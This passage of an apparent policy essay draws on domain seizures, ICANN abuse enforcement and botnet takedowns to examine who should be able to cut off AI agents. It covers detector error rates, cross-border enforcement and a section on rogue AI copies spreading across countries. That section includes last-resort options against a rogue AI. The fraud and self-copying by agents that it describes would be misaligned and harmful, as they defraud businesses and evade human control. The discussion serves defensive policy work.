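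US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) obtained warrants against ten domain names that it linked to child pornography. In *ICE Confirms Inadvertent Web Site Seizures*, Claburn (2011) quotes an ICE spokesperson admitting that "a higher level domain name" was also "inadvertently seized". This suggests that one target was a single address under mooo.com and that the parent domain was seized instead. ICE did not say who made the mistake.

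The government reversed the seizure on Sunday, but the notices took another three days to disappear completely, according to HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Federal Courts Order Seizure of Website Domains*, announced the ten intended seizures but did not mention mooo.com. At least one site owner had to assure visitors that he had nothing to do with child pornography, and there is no sign that anyone compensated the owners.

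Three years later a private company made a similar mistake on a larger scale. The mistake affected No-IP, a small firm in Nevada that gives people a fixed name for a home computer whose internet address keeps changing. Customers use the name to reach security cameras or run game servers. Criminals also used the service, so that the computers they had infected could always find the machines that controlled them.

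Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, set out the company's case in a blog post. Microsoft had detected two related families of malware more than 7.4 million times in a year, and the malware's developers used No-IP's domains, rather than those of similar services, 93 per cent of the time. Boscovich also wrote that No-IP had done too little despite many reports of abuse from security researchers.

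Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 of No-IP's domains. The judge heard only Microsoft's side and granted the request on 26 June 2014. Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014) quotes the order, in which the judge found good cause to expect "immediate and irreparable harm" unless the court restrained No-IP's parent company, Vitalwerks. No-IP says it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when its chief executive was served with the order at his family home.

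Microsoft told the judge that criminals were using more than 18,400 addresses under the 23 domains. It was supposed to block those and let all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the volume. Krebs on Security (2014), a news site about computer crime, reported No-IP's estimate that four million addresses had gone offline, whereas only a little over 2,000 of the addresses on Microsoft's list were still active. On those figures, Microsoft took down about 2,000 addresses for each active one it was targeting. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) later raised the total to nearly five million addresses, belonging to 1.8 million customers.

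Microsoft said on 1 July that it had restored all service, which No-IP disputed. The next day, Microsoft agreed to return the domains, and No-IP had the last of them back on 3 July. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users were back online after nearly a week.

The companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved and blamed the outage on a technical error. The terms were confidential (The Register, 2014), so outsiders do not know whether Microsoft paid No-IP anything. The customers seem to have borne their own losses. No-IP (2014) gives the example of Steve Smith, a student whose game had just appeared in Apple's app store. The game stopped working, got bad reviews and took almost a week to fix. Courthouse News reported that Microsoft later won a $750,000 judgment against the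 two men it accused of being behind the malware, but the money was for Microsoft, not the customers.

The seizure did disrupt the criminals, and The Register describes the effect as significant. Still, it is hard to see why Microsoft needed to surprise No-IP. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and the police. No-IP could have deleted the 2,000 active addresses one at a time. Microsoft could not do that without first taking over everyone else's addresses too.

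Microsoft has continued to use such court orders. In a later case over the Amadey and StealC malware, it sued five unnamed people associated with the domains, obtained a temporary order, and asked for another directing registries and registrars to act. An order against domains that criminals registered themselves is much less risky than one against a service that millions of people share.

### Acting on evidence that nobody had tested

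A cut-off can hit its intended target and still be a mistake. ICE seized the hip-hop blog Dajaz1.com over Thanksgiving weekend in 2010. The agent in charge had followed links on the blog to four songs, and representatives of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) told him that the songs were unauthorised. A judge approved the seizure on that evidence, according to Kravitz's *Feds Seized Hip-Hop Site for a Year, Waiting for Proof of Infringement*.

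The blog's owner, Andre Nasib, said that people in the music industry had sent him the songs. EFF says that artists and labels supplied many of the allegedly infringing links, including Kanye West and a vice president of a major label. If so, the RIAA was a poor choice to check the claim, because its members might have given permission without telling it.

The government spent the next year waiting for the RIAA. It obtained three extensions in secret, so Nasib's lawyer could not oppose them. In July and September 2011, the agent told the court, in almost the same words, that he had sent rights holders a sample of the blog's content and was waiting for their answer. Techdirt's *Judge Lets Feds Censor Blog For Over A Year* (2012) found that the judge signed one extension six days after the previous one expired. The last extension expired on 11 November, and the government kept the domain for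 about a month after that.

Nasib got the blog back in December 2011, nearly 13 months after the seizure. The government never charged him, and its only explanation was that returning the site was "the appropriate and just result". The RIAA maintained that Dajaz1 had made thousands of other songs available without permission, but no court ever tested that claim. According to Techdirt, Nasib's lawyer said the lost year had nearly killed the blog. There is again no sign of compensation.

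The government reversed its seizure of mooo.com in two days but took more than a year to reverse its seizure of Dajaz1. Thousands of people complained about mooo.com at once, and anyone who visited the sites could see the mistake. Dajaz1 had only one owner, and its court file was sealed. A mistaken cut-off of a single agent could also last a long time, particularly if the operator is small and users can easily switch to another agent.

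No court ordered the outage at itch.io, a site that sells independent video games. In late 2024 one of its users made a fan page for *Funko Fusion*, a game based on the toy company Funko's figures. BrandShield, which looks for misuse of Funko's trademarks with what it calls an "AI-driven platform", reported the page to both itch.io's hosting company and iwantmyname, the site's domain registrar.

In an account reprinted in Aftermath's *Itch Goes Down, Blames...The Company That Makes Funko Pops*, Leaf Corcoran, who runs itch.io, says the reports alleged fraud and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). He removed the page at once and told both companies. The hosting company closed the case, but the registrar never answered him. Five or six days later, all of itch.io went offline. Corcoran suspects that nobody at the registrar read his reply and that an automatic system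 disabled the domain when the deadline passed.

Itch.io was back by the next morning, but for several hours the makers of its more than one million games (Popverse, 2024) could not sell them there. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* notes that visitors could still reach the site through its numerical address, though few buyers would have known it.

Everyone involved blamed somebody else for the shutdown. In Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024), Funko and BrandShield both say that they asked for the removal of one page, not the whole site. Corcoran calls BrandShield "the malicious actor" because he thinks it falsely reported phishing to get faster action than a trademark complaint would. He also saw that the domain's status was "serverHold", which registries normally set, while registrars use "clientHold". The .io registry may therefore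 have been involved too, but none of these statements explains this.

If BrandShield called a fan page phishing, it should not have. But the registrar probably deserves most of the blame, because it had the power to check the claim and had received a reply from the site's owner. The page was already gone, so the registrar could have avoided the problem by looking for it.

### The harm from doing too little

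A registrar that hesitates over every complaint can do more harm than one that sometimes makes a mistake. While it waits, a phishing site keeps collecting passwords, and a fake investment site can take someone's savings in an afternoon.

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, has required registrars and registries by contract to act against "DNS abuse". A registrar with actionable evidence of it must act promptly to stop or disrupt it. The term covers malware, botnets, phishing, the secret redirection of visitors to fake sites, and spam that delivers any of these. It does not cover trademark or copyright disputes, so people with such disputes have a reason to report them as DNS abuse. The contracts do not apply to country endings such as .io, but a registrar that sells both kinds of name may well handle all complaints the same way.

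ICANN's enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 domain names and disable 328 phishing websites in its first two months, according to ICANN (2024). After two years, ICANN had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480. The investigations directly involved more than 25,000 abusive names, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary by the registrar NiceNIC. About 66 per cent of the investigations led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse. Another 8 per cent led to steps that disrupted it, often because somebody had broken into an honest owner's website. Suspending the name in such a case would punish the owner for the break-in.

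ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), a briefing by the staff who enforce the contracts, gives a better measure of earlier neglect. After a formal notice of breach, one registry changed its systems, then found and dealt with more than 450,000 malicious domain names within a few months. In January 2026 ICANN gave notice to another company, under a different part of the contract, for failing to investigate reports linking nearly 20,000 names to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. Even if only a small fraction of those names were fraudulent, leaving them alone could easily have harmed the public more than a few hours without itch.io did.

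But acting on every complaint would have been much worse. Most of the complaints ICANN receives give it nothing to act on. In April 2026 it closed 1,115 complaints of all kinds about registrars and classed 935 of them, or 84 per cent, as out of scope (ICANN 2026). Complaints about abuse rose by roughly 52 per cent between January 2025 and January 2026. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and, the same day, complained to ICANN that the registrars had not dealt with them.

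None of these figures counts names that registrars suspended by mistake. The duty encourages registrars to suspend names, since ICANN can act against a registrar that ignores good evidence but the duty contains no penalty for suspending too readily. In practice the pressure is fairly weak. From April 2024 to early December 2025, ICANN issued only four formal notices of breach under the new duties. It sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, but ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) gives unpaid fees as the main reason.

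Under a further proposal, a registrar that found one of a customer's domain names to be abusive would have to investigate the customer's other names, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. This would help with criminals who register hundreds of names at a time. But one false report could disrupt a customer's whole business unless the registrar checks the first name properly. A registry of agents would also have to decide whether to investigate an operator's other agents after finding one to be abusive.

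### A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time

A registry of agents would probably have to use software to detect misbehaviour, because there would be too many agents for people to watch. Suppose the registry lists a million agents and one in a thousand misbehaves. The software catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

The detector flags 990 of the 1,000 misbehaving agents and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. If the registry cuts off every agent the detector flags, it stops 10,980 agents, and only about 9 per cent of them are misbehaving. The detector classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly, but there are so many more good agents that its false alarms far outnumber its correct flags.

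Even if the detector caught every misbehaving agent, the share of cut-offs that are deserved would still be about 9 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about half. So would using the original detector on a group in which one agent in a hundred misbehaves, such as agents that several shops have already complained about.

The registry could also check each flagged agent again before cutting it off. How much this helps depends on whether the second check uses new information.

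| What the registry does | Misbehaving agents cut off | Good agents cut off | Share of cut-offs deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the detector alone | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Adds a second check that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Adds a second check that confirms every misbehaving agent but clears only half of the good ones | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |

The unrelated check is well worth using, because it spares almost 9,900 good agents from being cut off while letting another ten misbehaving ones through. The last row shows what might happen if the second check used the same logs as the detector and so repeated many of its mistakes.

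The judges in the Dajaz1 and No-IP cases were in roughly that position. Each could refuse, but each saw only what the applicant had supplied. At itch.io, Corcoran's reply contained new information that would have settled the matter, but apparently nobody read it. A registry should therefore get its second opinion from a source other than the applicant, for example by asking the operator for its log or a shop for the signed order.

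If people do the second check and spend ten minutes on each agent, checking 10,980 agents would take 1,830 hours, or a full working day for about 229 people. The registry also has to decide whether to suspend the agents while they wait. If each makes 200 calls an hour, suspending them all blocks just under 2 million legitimate calls an hour and prevents 198,000 harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful call does more than about ten times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one.

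A harmful payment call could easily do that much damage. A call from an agent that compares prices probably wouldn't, so the registry could leave such agents running until someone has investigated. It could also suspend only an agent's ability to pay, which would protect most of the money at stake and still let a wrongly flagged agent do much of its work.

These rates are made up, and nobody yet has a good estimate of how many agents misbehave. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the detector. A rival could send false complaints about a competitor's agent, so a detector that counts complaints would be least accurate for the agents with the most rivals. A rival could also lure an agent into behaviour that looks suspicious. This happened by accident in *Optional Traps*, when the gateway revoked a legitimate agent for using bait.

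### Who would misuse each power

The four candidates for the cut-off power would make different mistakes, and different people would try to take advantage of them.

| Who decides | How far one mistake spreads | Who could gain from misuse | How people would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, or the model provider behind it | To the operator's own users, or to every agent that uses the model | A provider that competes with its customers | Users lose the service and complain |
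| A government | To everyone who depends on the company that gets the order | Officials who dislike a critic, and companies that have their ear | Courts, legislators and reporters, unless the order is secret |
| A federation of registries | To every service that checks the registry | Rivals and fraudsters who send false reports | A public log, if it gives reasons |
| Each website or user | To one service, unless many follow the same supplier or list | A service that sells its own agent | Users compare sites, but cannot see why a site refused |

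An operator's mistake about its own agent usually matters least, because the operator can switch the agent back on without asking anyone. A provider's mistake can be as broad as a government's. If a provider bans a travel firm that competes with the provider's own booking agent, the firm can complain publicly, but only the provider knows all the reasons for the ban. The firm's best protection is being able to move to another provider's model.

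A government order can affect the most people in a single step. The suspension of Fable 5 affected every customer, including those who had nothing to do with the dispute. Misuse by officials should be easier to notice than misuse by a company, since a court or legislature can demand the documents, but this depends on how long the documents stay secret. In the Dajaz1 case, EFF helped get them released in May 2012, about five months after Nasib got his blog back.

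Private companies can also use a government's power. Microsoft needed a judge to take over No-IP's domains, but it wrote the request and ran the servers. In the Dajaz1 case, an industry group supplied the accusation, and its delay helped keep the blog offline. An AI company could likewise supply most of the evidence for an order against a competitor's model. The official signing the order would need someone independent to test that evidence, even if it is technically impressive.

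Registries are the most exposed to false reports, because one of their main purposes is to take complaints from strangers. A fraudster might report a competing seller's honest agents, or a shop might accuse a shopping agent that keeps sending customers to cheaper rivals. A registry should be most careful with reports that allege something urgent, because urgency leads registries to skip their checks.

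A mistaken block by a single website has the smallest effect, because the user can usually go elsewhere. But a shop can profit from a block that it presents as security, as Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing. Such misuse is hard to prove because the shop does not have to give a reason for the block. When a hundred sites refuse the same agent, they may all be using one supplier's list, and the agent's operator might spend weeks complaining to the sites instead of the supplier.

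By this test, the best power to try first is usually the most local one that works. Microsoft could have asked No-IP to delete particular addresses, and a registry could ask an operator to stop one instance before suspending the operator's key. An exception is when the operator is the attacker, since a warning would give it time to move.

Whoever holds the power should also publish how many cut-offs it made, how many it later reversed, and how long each of those lasted. ICANN's figures on abusive domain names would be much more useful if they included a count of reversals. A low count would not prove that a registry was accurate, because it might be ignoring operators who complain. An outside reviewer could check by picking a few hundred suspended agents at random and asking the shops involved what happened.

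## Stopping agents across borders and keeping them stopped

A court or registry that has identified the right agent may still be unable to stop it, because the operator, the server and the victims can be in different countries. Police and technology companies have faced this problem for years with botnets. A large botnet can have machines in almost every country, and its owner works hard to keep them running.

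### Four ways to stop a botnet

An infected computer in a botnet regularly contacts a control server for instructions. Police can seize a server in their own country, but they need the other country's help to seize one abroad. Most large botnets have many servers, so police in several countries try to seize them all on the same day, before the attacker can switch to another.

The malware often finds its control server through a domain name. If a registry gives investigators control of the name, they can point it at a computer of their own, known as a sinkhole. Infected machines that contact the sinkhole get no instructions, but the malware stays on them. The sinkhole records their addresses so that internet providers can warn the owners.

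Once police control the servers, they can also use the attacker's own update system to send infected machines a file that disables or deletes the malware. They normally need a court's approval because they are changing software on other people's computers without asking, and a court's authority generally ends at the border.

None of this prevents the attacker from building another botnet. An arrest might, if the police know who the attacker is and the country where the attacker lives is willing to help.

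For a harmful agent, the equivalent steps would be to shut down its rented server, suspend its domain name or signing key, delete the program, and arrest the operator.

### Conficker, 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. It appeared in November 2008, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, and infected more than five million computers. Each day an infected machine generated 250 new domain names and tried to contact them all. The worm's author knew what the names would be and could reach every machine by registering just one of them.

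Researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, so they could register them before the attackers did. FireEye, a security company, had tried this against another botnet in late 2008, but it ran short of money after about two weeks and the attackers got their botnet back. By January 2009 another company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how a group of volunteers took over the work. Registries, researchers, Microsoft, the FBI and ICANN met in Atlanta on 3 February 2009. ICANN waived its registration fees for the first time in response to an attack. By 12 February the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. Many members did this on nights and weekends, and no law gave the group any authority.

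The author released a new version within days and another soon afterwards. From 1 April, the later version would choose from 50,000 domain names a day under at least 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get all the registries that run those endings to help. ICANN had never tried to contact them all in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong.

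Most registries agreed to block the names. China helped quickly, although the group had expected difficulty, and some analysts said it even took over names that already had owners without first checking who the owners were. A few registries replied that the request would break their national law, and others would not block names without a court order. Piscitello (2010) points out in *Conficker Summary and Review*, ICANN's own history of the episode, that waiting even one day for a court order can weaken the response when the worm generates a new list every day.

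The group needed almost every registry to help. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so if it picked them at random, a single name that the group missed would have reached about 1 per cent of the machines that day. But if the names were spread evenly over 110 endings, one registry that refused to help would have left about 450 names open, which together could have reached about 99 per cent of the machines in a day.

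The group had already made mistakes with the shorter lists. In March it missed two domain names, and nearly a million machines in all received the new version. That version also let infected machines pass updates to one another without any domain name. In April the worm's author used the botnet to install fake antivirus software, and close to a million people paid for it, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The FBI and police in several other countries arrested people linked to the fraud in 2011.

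The blocking worked well enough that the attackers eventually abandoned the botnet. The Rendon Group reports that members saw not cleaning the infected machines as their biggest failure. About seven million machines still had the worm in October 2009, and nearly a million still had it after six years. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. This may be a little unfair to the centres, because Germany's opened only in 2010, after much of the country's work on Conficker, and internet providers may have seen little reason to clean up a botnet that no longer did anything.

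The group also made very few mistakes that hurt anyone. It occasionally shut down a legitimate website but returned it promptly when the owner complained. The domain names it blocked were mostly random strings of letters that nobody wanted, which probably also explains why so many countries were willing to block them without a treaty.

### Emotet, 2021

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its owners later sold access to the computers they had infected, including to ransomware gangs. On 26 January 2021 police took over its control servers. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies that help police forces and prosecutors work together, coordinated the operation. Their *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the eight countries involved: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada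 and Ukraine.

British police and their partners spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's servers before the takedown, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) reports that German investigators had started in August 2018. The operation took at least 700 servers offline.

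The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have had Emotet in the previous ten months. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, and the victims' computers downloaded the file as a routine update. It cut the connection to Emotet but left any other malware in place. According to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), German police used the same infrastructure to uninstall Emotet on 25 April.

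Foreign police had therefore changed software on American computers, with the FBI's cooperation. The Justice Department stressed that the operation affected only what the criminals had installed. Few owners would object to having a virus removed. A foreign police force that sent a similar update to a company's working agents would meet much more resistance, because the company might think the agents had done nothing wrong.

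Eight countries took part, but some of the servers were still out of their reach. SC Media reported that Team Cymru, a security company, helped block parts of the network that the authorities could not legally seize. The FBI also notified authorities in more than 50 countries where hosting companies had compromised addresses on their networks.

Emotet returned almost ten months after the operation, with new infections on 15 November 2021 described in *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021). The group had used another botnet, TrickBot, to install a new version of Emotet on machines TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Police had arrested two people, but evidently not everyone who could rebuild the botnet.

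The group could also afford new servers. The National Crime Agency found that over two years the group had moved $10.5 million through one cryptocurrency platform and spent less than $500,000 on its infrastructure. About two years of police work had stopped Emotet for ten months. That was still valuable, since the botnet had been an important entry point for ransomware and was small when it returned. But a country that relied on this method against agents would have to keep funding new operations.

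### Operation Endgame, 2026

Police now treat botnet disruption as continuing work. Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, has attacked different criminal networks in phases since 2024. According to *Opération Endgame* (Baba Aissa, 2026), the phase announced on 24 June 2026 took hundreds of servers offline, recovered 27 million stolen login credentials and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency. Its targets included StealC, password-stealing software that criminals can rent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*).

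On 12 November, Europol and nine countries announced another phase. It again targeted StealC, along with two other kinds of malware, Gootloader and CastleRAT (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Investigators seized 235 servers this time (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*).

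StealC had either recovered from the June operation within five months or partly survived it. Neither would be surprising, because the many criminals who rent the malware have a reason to keep it going. The police have not said how long they prepared for the November phase, and it is too early to know how long its effects will last. The Dutch police say in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that Gootloader had long been hard to catch because its makers kept changing how it worked.

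Police have become more careful with innocent people's websites. The Gootloader malware spread through legitimate sites that its makers had hacked, and in November police and their partners cleaned 681 websites and seized 218 domain names. Palmer (2026) reports in *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* that they removed another kind of malware from 15,000 sites in June. The owners of cleaned sites could keep using them, unlike the customers who lost their addresses when Microsoft took over No-IP's domains.

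Some botnets have no control server to seize. Machines infected with Sality, up to a million at its peak, communicate directly with one another. On 31 August 2026, after years of effort, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania redirected the machines' traffic to a sinkhole, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

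Mozi, a botnet of home routers and similar devices, also has no central server. Each device carries a copy of the malware and a list of other infected devices. In late 2023, either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to kill it. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, monitored the network for ten months and still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, nearly two years after the update. Researchers had found 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019. The malware was still spreading through the same old security flaws, apparently with nobody controlling it.

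Mozi is the closest parallel to an agent that has copied itself onto other people's machines. Deleting the copies would not be enough if the flaws that let them in remained. But an agent needs much more computing power than a router can provide, so it would have fewer places to hide.

### Ukraine's request to ICANN

Registries around the world helped against Conficker because it threatened everyone and the domain names involved were worthless. They might well help again, even two or twenty years after its author was last heard from. They are much less likely to agree when one country asks them to act against another.

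On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister asked ICANN to revoke the domain endings .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic equivalent) and .su (left over from the Soviet Union) (Fedorov, 2022). He also asked ICANN to help revoke the certificates of websites under those endings and to shut down the root servers in Russia, which tell computers where to look up each ending. He argued that these measures would protect people from Russian propaganda.

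ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" (quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*) and could not disconnect one country's domains at another country's request. He said doing so would permanently damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, also turned Ukraine down.

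A group of internet specialists and politicians, including current and former ICANN directors, agreed that disconnecting all of Russia would be wrong. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock, Osman and colleagues, 2022) argued that it would mostly hurt civilians, since Russia's military was unlikely to depend on foreign servers to look up domain names. The group expected any country disconnected this way to set up its own DNS root, and other countries to follow.

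One proposal was a list of sanctioned addresses and domain names, limited to targets such as military and propaganda agencies. A group of specialists would add entries only after due process and consensus, and each network could decide whether to use the list, much as mail servers do with Spamhaus. The list would be more precise than anything ICANN could do, because ICANN can remove .ru but not a single website under it.

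Namecheap, IONOS and GoDaddy, all large registrars, cut back their Russian business without waiting for an agreed list (Murphy, 2022). ICANN's refusal left the decision to individual companies, which had different rules and could not easily separate supporters of the war from its opponents.

### Russia's own certificate authority

Russia partly left the certificate system in March 2022. Sanctions were making it hard for Russian websites to renew foreign certificates, so the government set up its own certificate authority and offered certificates free. The Russian browsers Yandex Browser and Atom accepted them, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Groothuis and colleagues had warned the same month that revoking a government's certificates would achieve little, because the government could get replacements from an authority it controlled.

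Leaving has drawbacks for both sides. A Russian bank can use the new certificates to serve customers with Russian browsers, but other visitors see a warning unless they choose to trust the new authority. Those who trust it run the same risk that DigiNotar's victims did. Foreign browser makers lose influence over what Russian users trust.

A federation of agent registries would face similar limits. If it expelled a country's registry, shops in that country could keep accepting the registry's agents, perhaps because the government required them to. The expulsion would still protect shops elsewhere that followed the federation's rules. But if the federation expelled registries for political reasons, more countries would build their own systems, and the federation would have fewer partners to call on in an emergency like Conficker.

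### A foreign operator, a foreign host or a downloaded model

Suppose the agent that cheated the shoe shop with forged courier records has an operator in one country and a rented server in another, and the shop is in France. The table shows what each kind of authority could still do.

| | The operator is abroad | The server is abroad | The operator has downloaded the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with the model provider behind it | The provider can ban the operator's account from anywhere | The operator can stop the agent, and the provider can cut off the model | The operator can stop the agent; the model's developer cannot |
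| Government (central) | It can give orders to a provider at home, or ask the operator's country for help | It can ask the host's country to act | It can seize machines at home or order a local host to shut them down |
| Registries (federated) | They can suspend the agent at every service that checks | The same | The same, if the agent is registered |
| Each service (decentralised) | It can block the agent immediately | The same | The same, if it recognises the agent |

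A provider can often act across borders more easily than a court can, because its terms of use apply wherever its customers are. Anthropic banned the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign without asking the country where its members lived. A government can also use the reach of large providers in its territory, as the US did with its June 2026 directive, which cut off customers worldwide from two models. France could not easily do the same to an American model, although the European Commission has its own powers over models sold in the EU.

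When an agent is hosted abroad, the French authorities need another government's help to stop it, unless the hosting company helps voluntarily. Formal requests for legal help can take months. The federation can suspend a registered agent in a day without a treaty, because its members follow common rules. A suspended agent can keep running, but it can no longer cheat shops that check its registration.

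A provider cannot cut off an agent that runs on a downloaded model, because the operator has the model's files and can run them without contacting the developer. The developer can stop offering the files or withdraw the licence, but existing copies will continue to work. An operator can also change a copy to weaken its safeguards. A law that required developers to include a remote off switch would be hard to enforce against copies with the switch removed, or models from countries without such a law.

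Remote control would also have drawbacks for defenders. Hugging Face used a downloadable model to analyse the July attack, and if the model's developer had been able to shut down every copy, it could have interrupted that work.

The largest downloadable models need expensive processors, which many operators will rent, so hosting companies can still stop some of these agents. Smaller models can run on a personal computer, so the best remaining defence against them is often at the bank or shop the agent is trying to use. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on an effective altruism forum, similarly argues that being able to stop far more powerful AIs when they try to do harm would also protect against open-source models, whereas containing an AI at its source would not. But every bank and shop would then have to defend itself well, including small ones with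 no security staff.

### An AI with copies everywhere

In the worst case, copies of a hostile AI would be running in many countries and nobody could find them all. The July agents, by contrast, still depended on models that OpenAI ran and could shut down.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts. A government could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics over a wide area, try to shut down the internet worldwide, or release a specialised AI to fight the hostile one. Vermeer chose options that one country could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone, which makes them appealing when there is no time to negotiate.

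Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), which summarises the study, reports that none of the three options is a reliable solution. All have very uncertain effects and would catastrophically harm other people. Vox notes that models already run in several data centres, so stopping a hostile AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

An internet shutdown looks especially poor by the tests used for ordinary agents. It would cut off hospitals and banks along with the AI, while each copy could keep running on the machine it already occupied. Defenders would also lose the means to coordinate. Even blocking a list of domain names to contain the Conficker worm took constant email and conference calls. The study is useful mainly because it gives governments a reason to find and stop agents early rather than count on a desperate measure later.

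They would also need to know who they were dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that identifying who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response. Hugging Face had the same problem on a much smaller scale in July. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against an innocent country.

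### Recognising another country's suspensions

Countries could save time by agreeing to enforce one another's suspensions. If a French authority suspended the fraudulent agent, hosts and registries in the other countries would have to stop serving it without waiting for their own authorities to investigate.

The European Union already has a similar arrangement for terrorist material. Since June 2022, an EU regulation has allowed an authority in one member state to order a hosting company in another to remove such material within an hour. The company must comply first, but the authority in its own country can then review the order, normally within 72 hours, and cancel its effect if the order seriously breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. This works among states that share a court and a charter of rights, but most of the world's countries have no such shared system.

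Mutual recognition would also spread mistakes. If 30 countries each wrongly suspended ten agents a year, each would have to enforce 300 wrongful suspensions, 290 of them issued by other countries.

Censorship is the more serious danger. A government could suspend an agent that helps people find banned news, claiming it is a security threat, and the other countries in the agreement would then help to silence it. Russia similarly tried, repeatedly, to use Interpol, which circulates requests for arrests, against Bill Browder, a financier who had campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials. Interpol rejected requests it considered political, and its member countries can decide for themselves whether to act on those it circulates.

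A narrow agreement would still be worth having. It could cover conduct that is a crime in both countries and leaves evidence that others can check, such as breaking into computers, using stolen credentials or forging payment records. It should exclude cases based on what an agent publishes. A foreign suspension could take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless a local authority confirmed it. Operators in countries outside the agreement could still run their agents, but those agents would find it harder to use hosts and shops in the countries that signed.

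For everything else, countries could share evidence and let the recipients decide what to do. The FBI did this with Emotet when it notified authorities in more than 50 countries, some of which would never have accepted US orders. A Brazilian registry that received the shoe shop's signed orders and the forged courier records could check both with the courier, even if it had no reason to trust the French authority that sent them.

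## Notice, reasons and appeal

The harder it is to escape a cut-off, the more an agent's operator and users need a way to contest it. Nobody has much experience of such disputes over agents. The closest large example is from July 2024, when a certificate authority had to revoke tens of thousands of certificates within a day and one customer went to court to stop the revocation.

### DigiCert and Alegeus

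A customer can prove to DigiCert that it controls a domain name by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's records. In some cases the value must start with an underscore, so that it can never match the name of a real site. DigiCert (2024) explains that when it rebuilt its software from August 2019 onwards, it left the underscore out of one path through the system. This affected about 0.4 per cent of the relevant checks.

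The fault was almost certainly harmless, because the odds of an accidental match were less than 1 in 10^45. But the CA/Browser Forum's rules give an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that the domain check is unreliable, and DigiCert told its customers that there were no exceptions. Google had also decided just a month earlier to drop Entrust, partly for revoking faulty certificates too slowly. heise's *DigiCert* reports that the fault affected 6,807 customers and 83,267 certificates.

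The times below come mostly from DigiCert's public incident report, *DigiCert* (2024), which Rowley opened, and from a statement the company's lawyers later added to it.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke the certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, about 18:50 | A federal court in Utah orders DigiCert not to revoke Alegeus's certificates for seven days, or until a hearing |
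| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert extends the deadline for all customers to 3 August |
| 1 August | DigiCert gives up trying to separate urgent cases from ordinary ones |
| 2 August | DigiCert and Alegeus jointly ask the court to lift the order |
| 3 August | The court lifts the order; DigiCert finishes revoking the website certificates |

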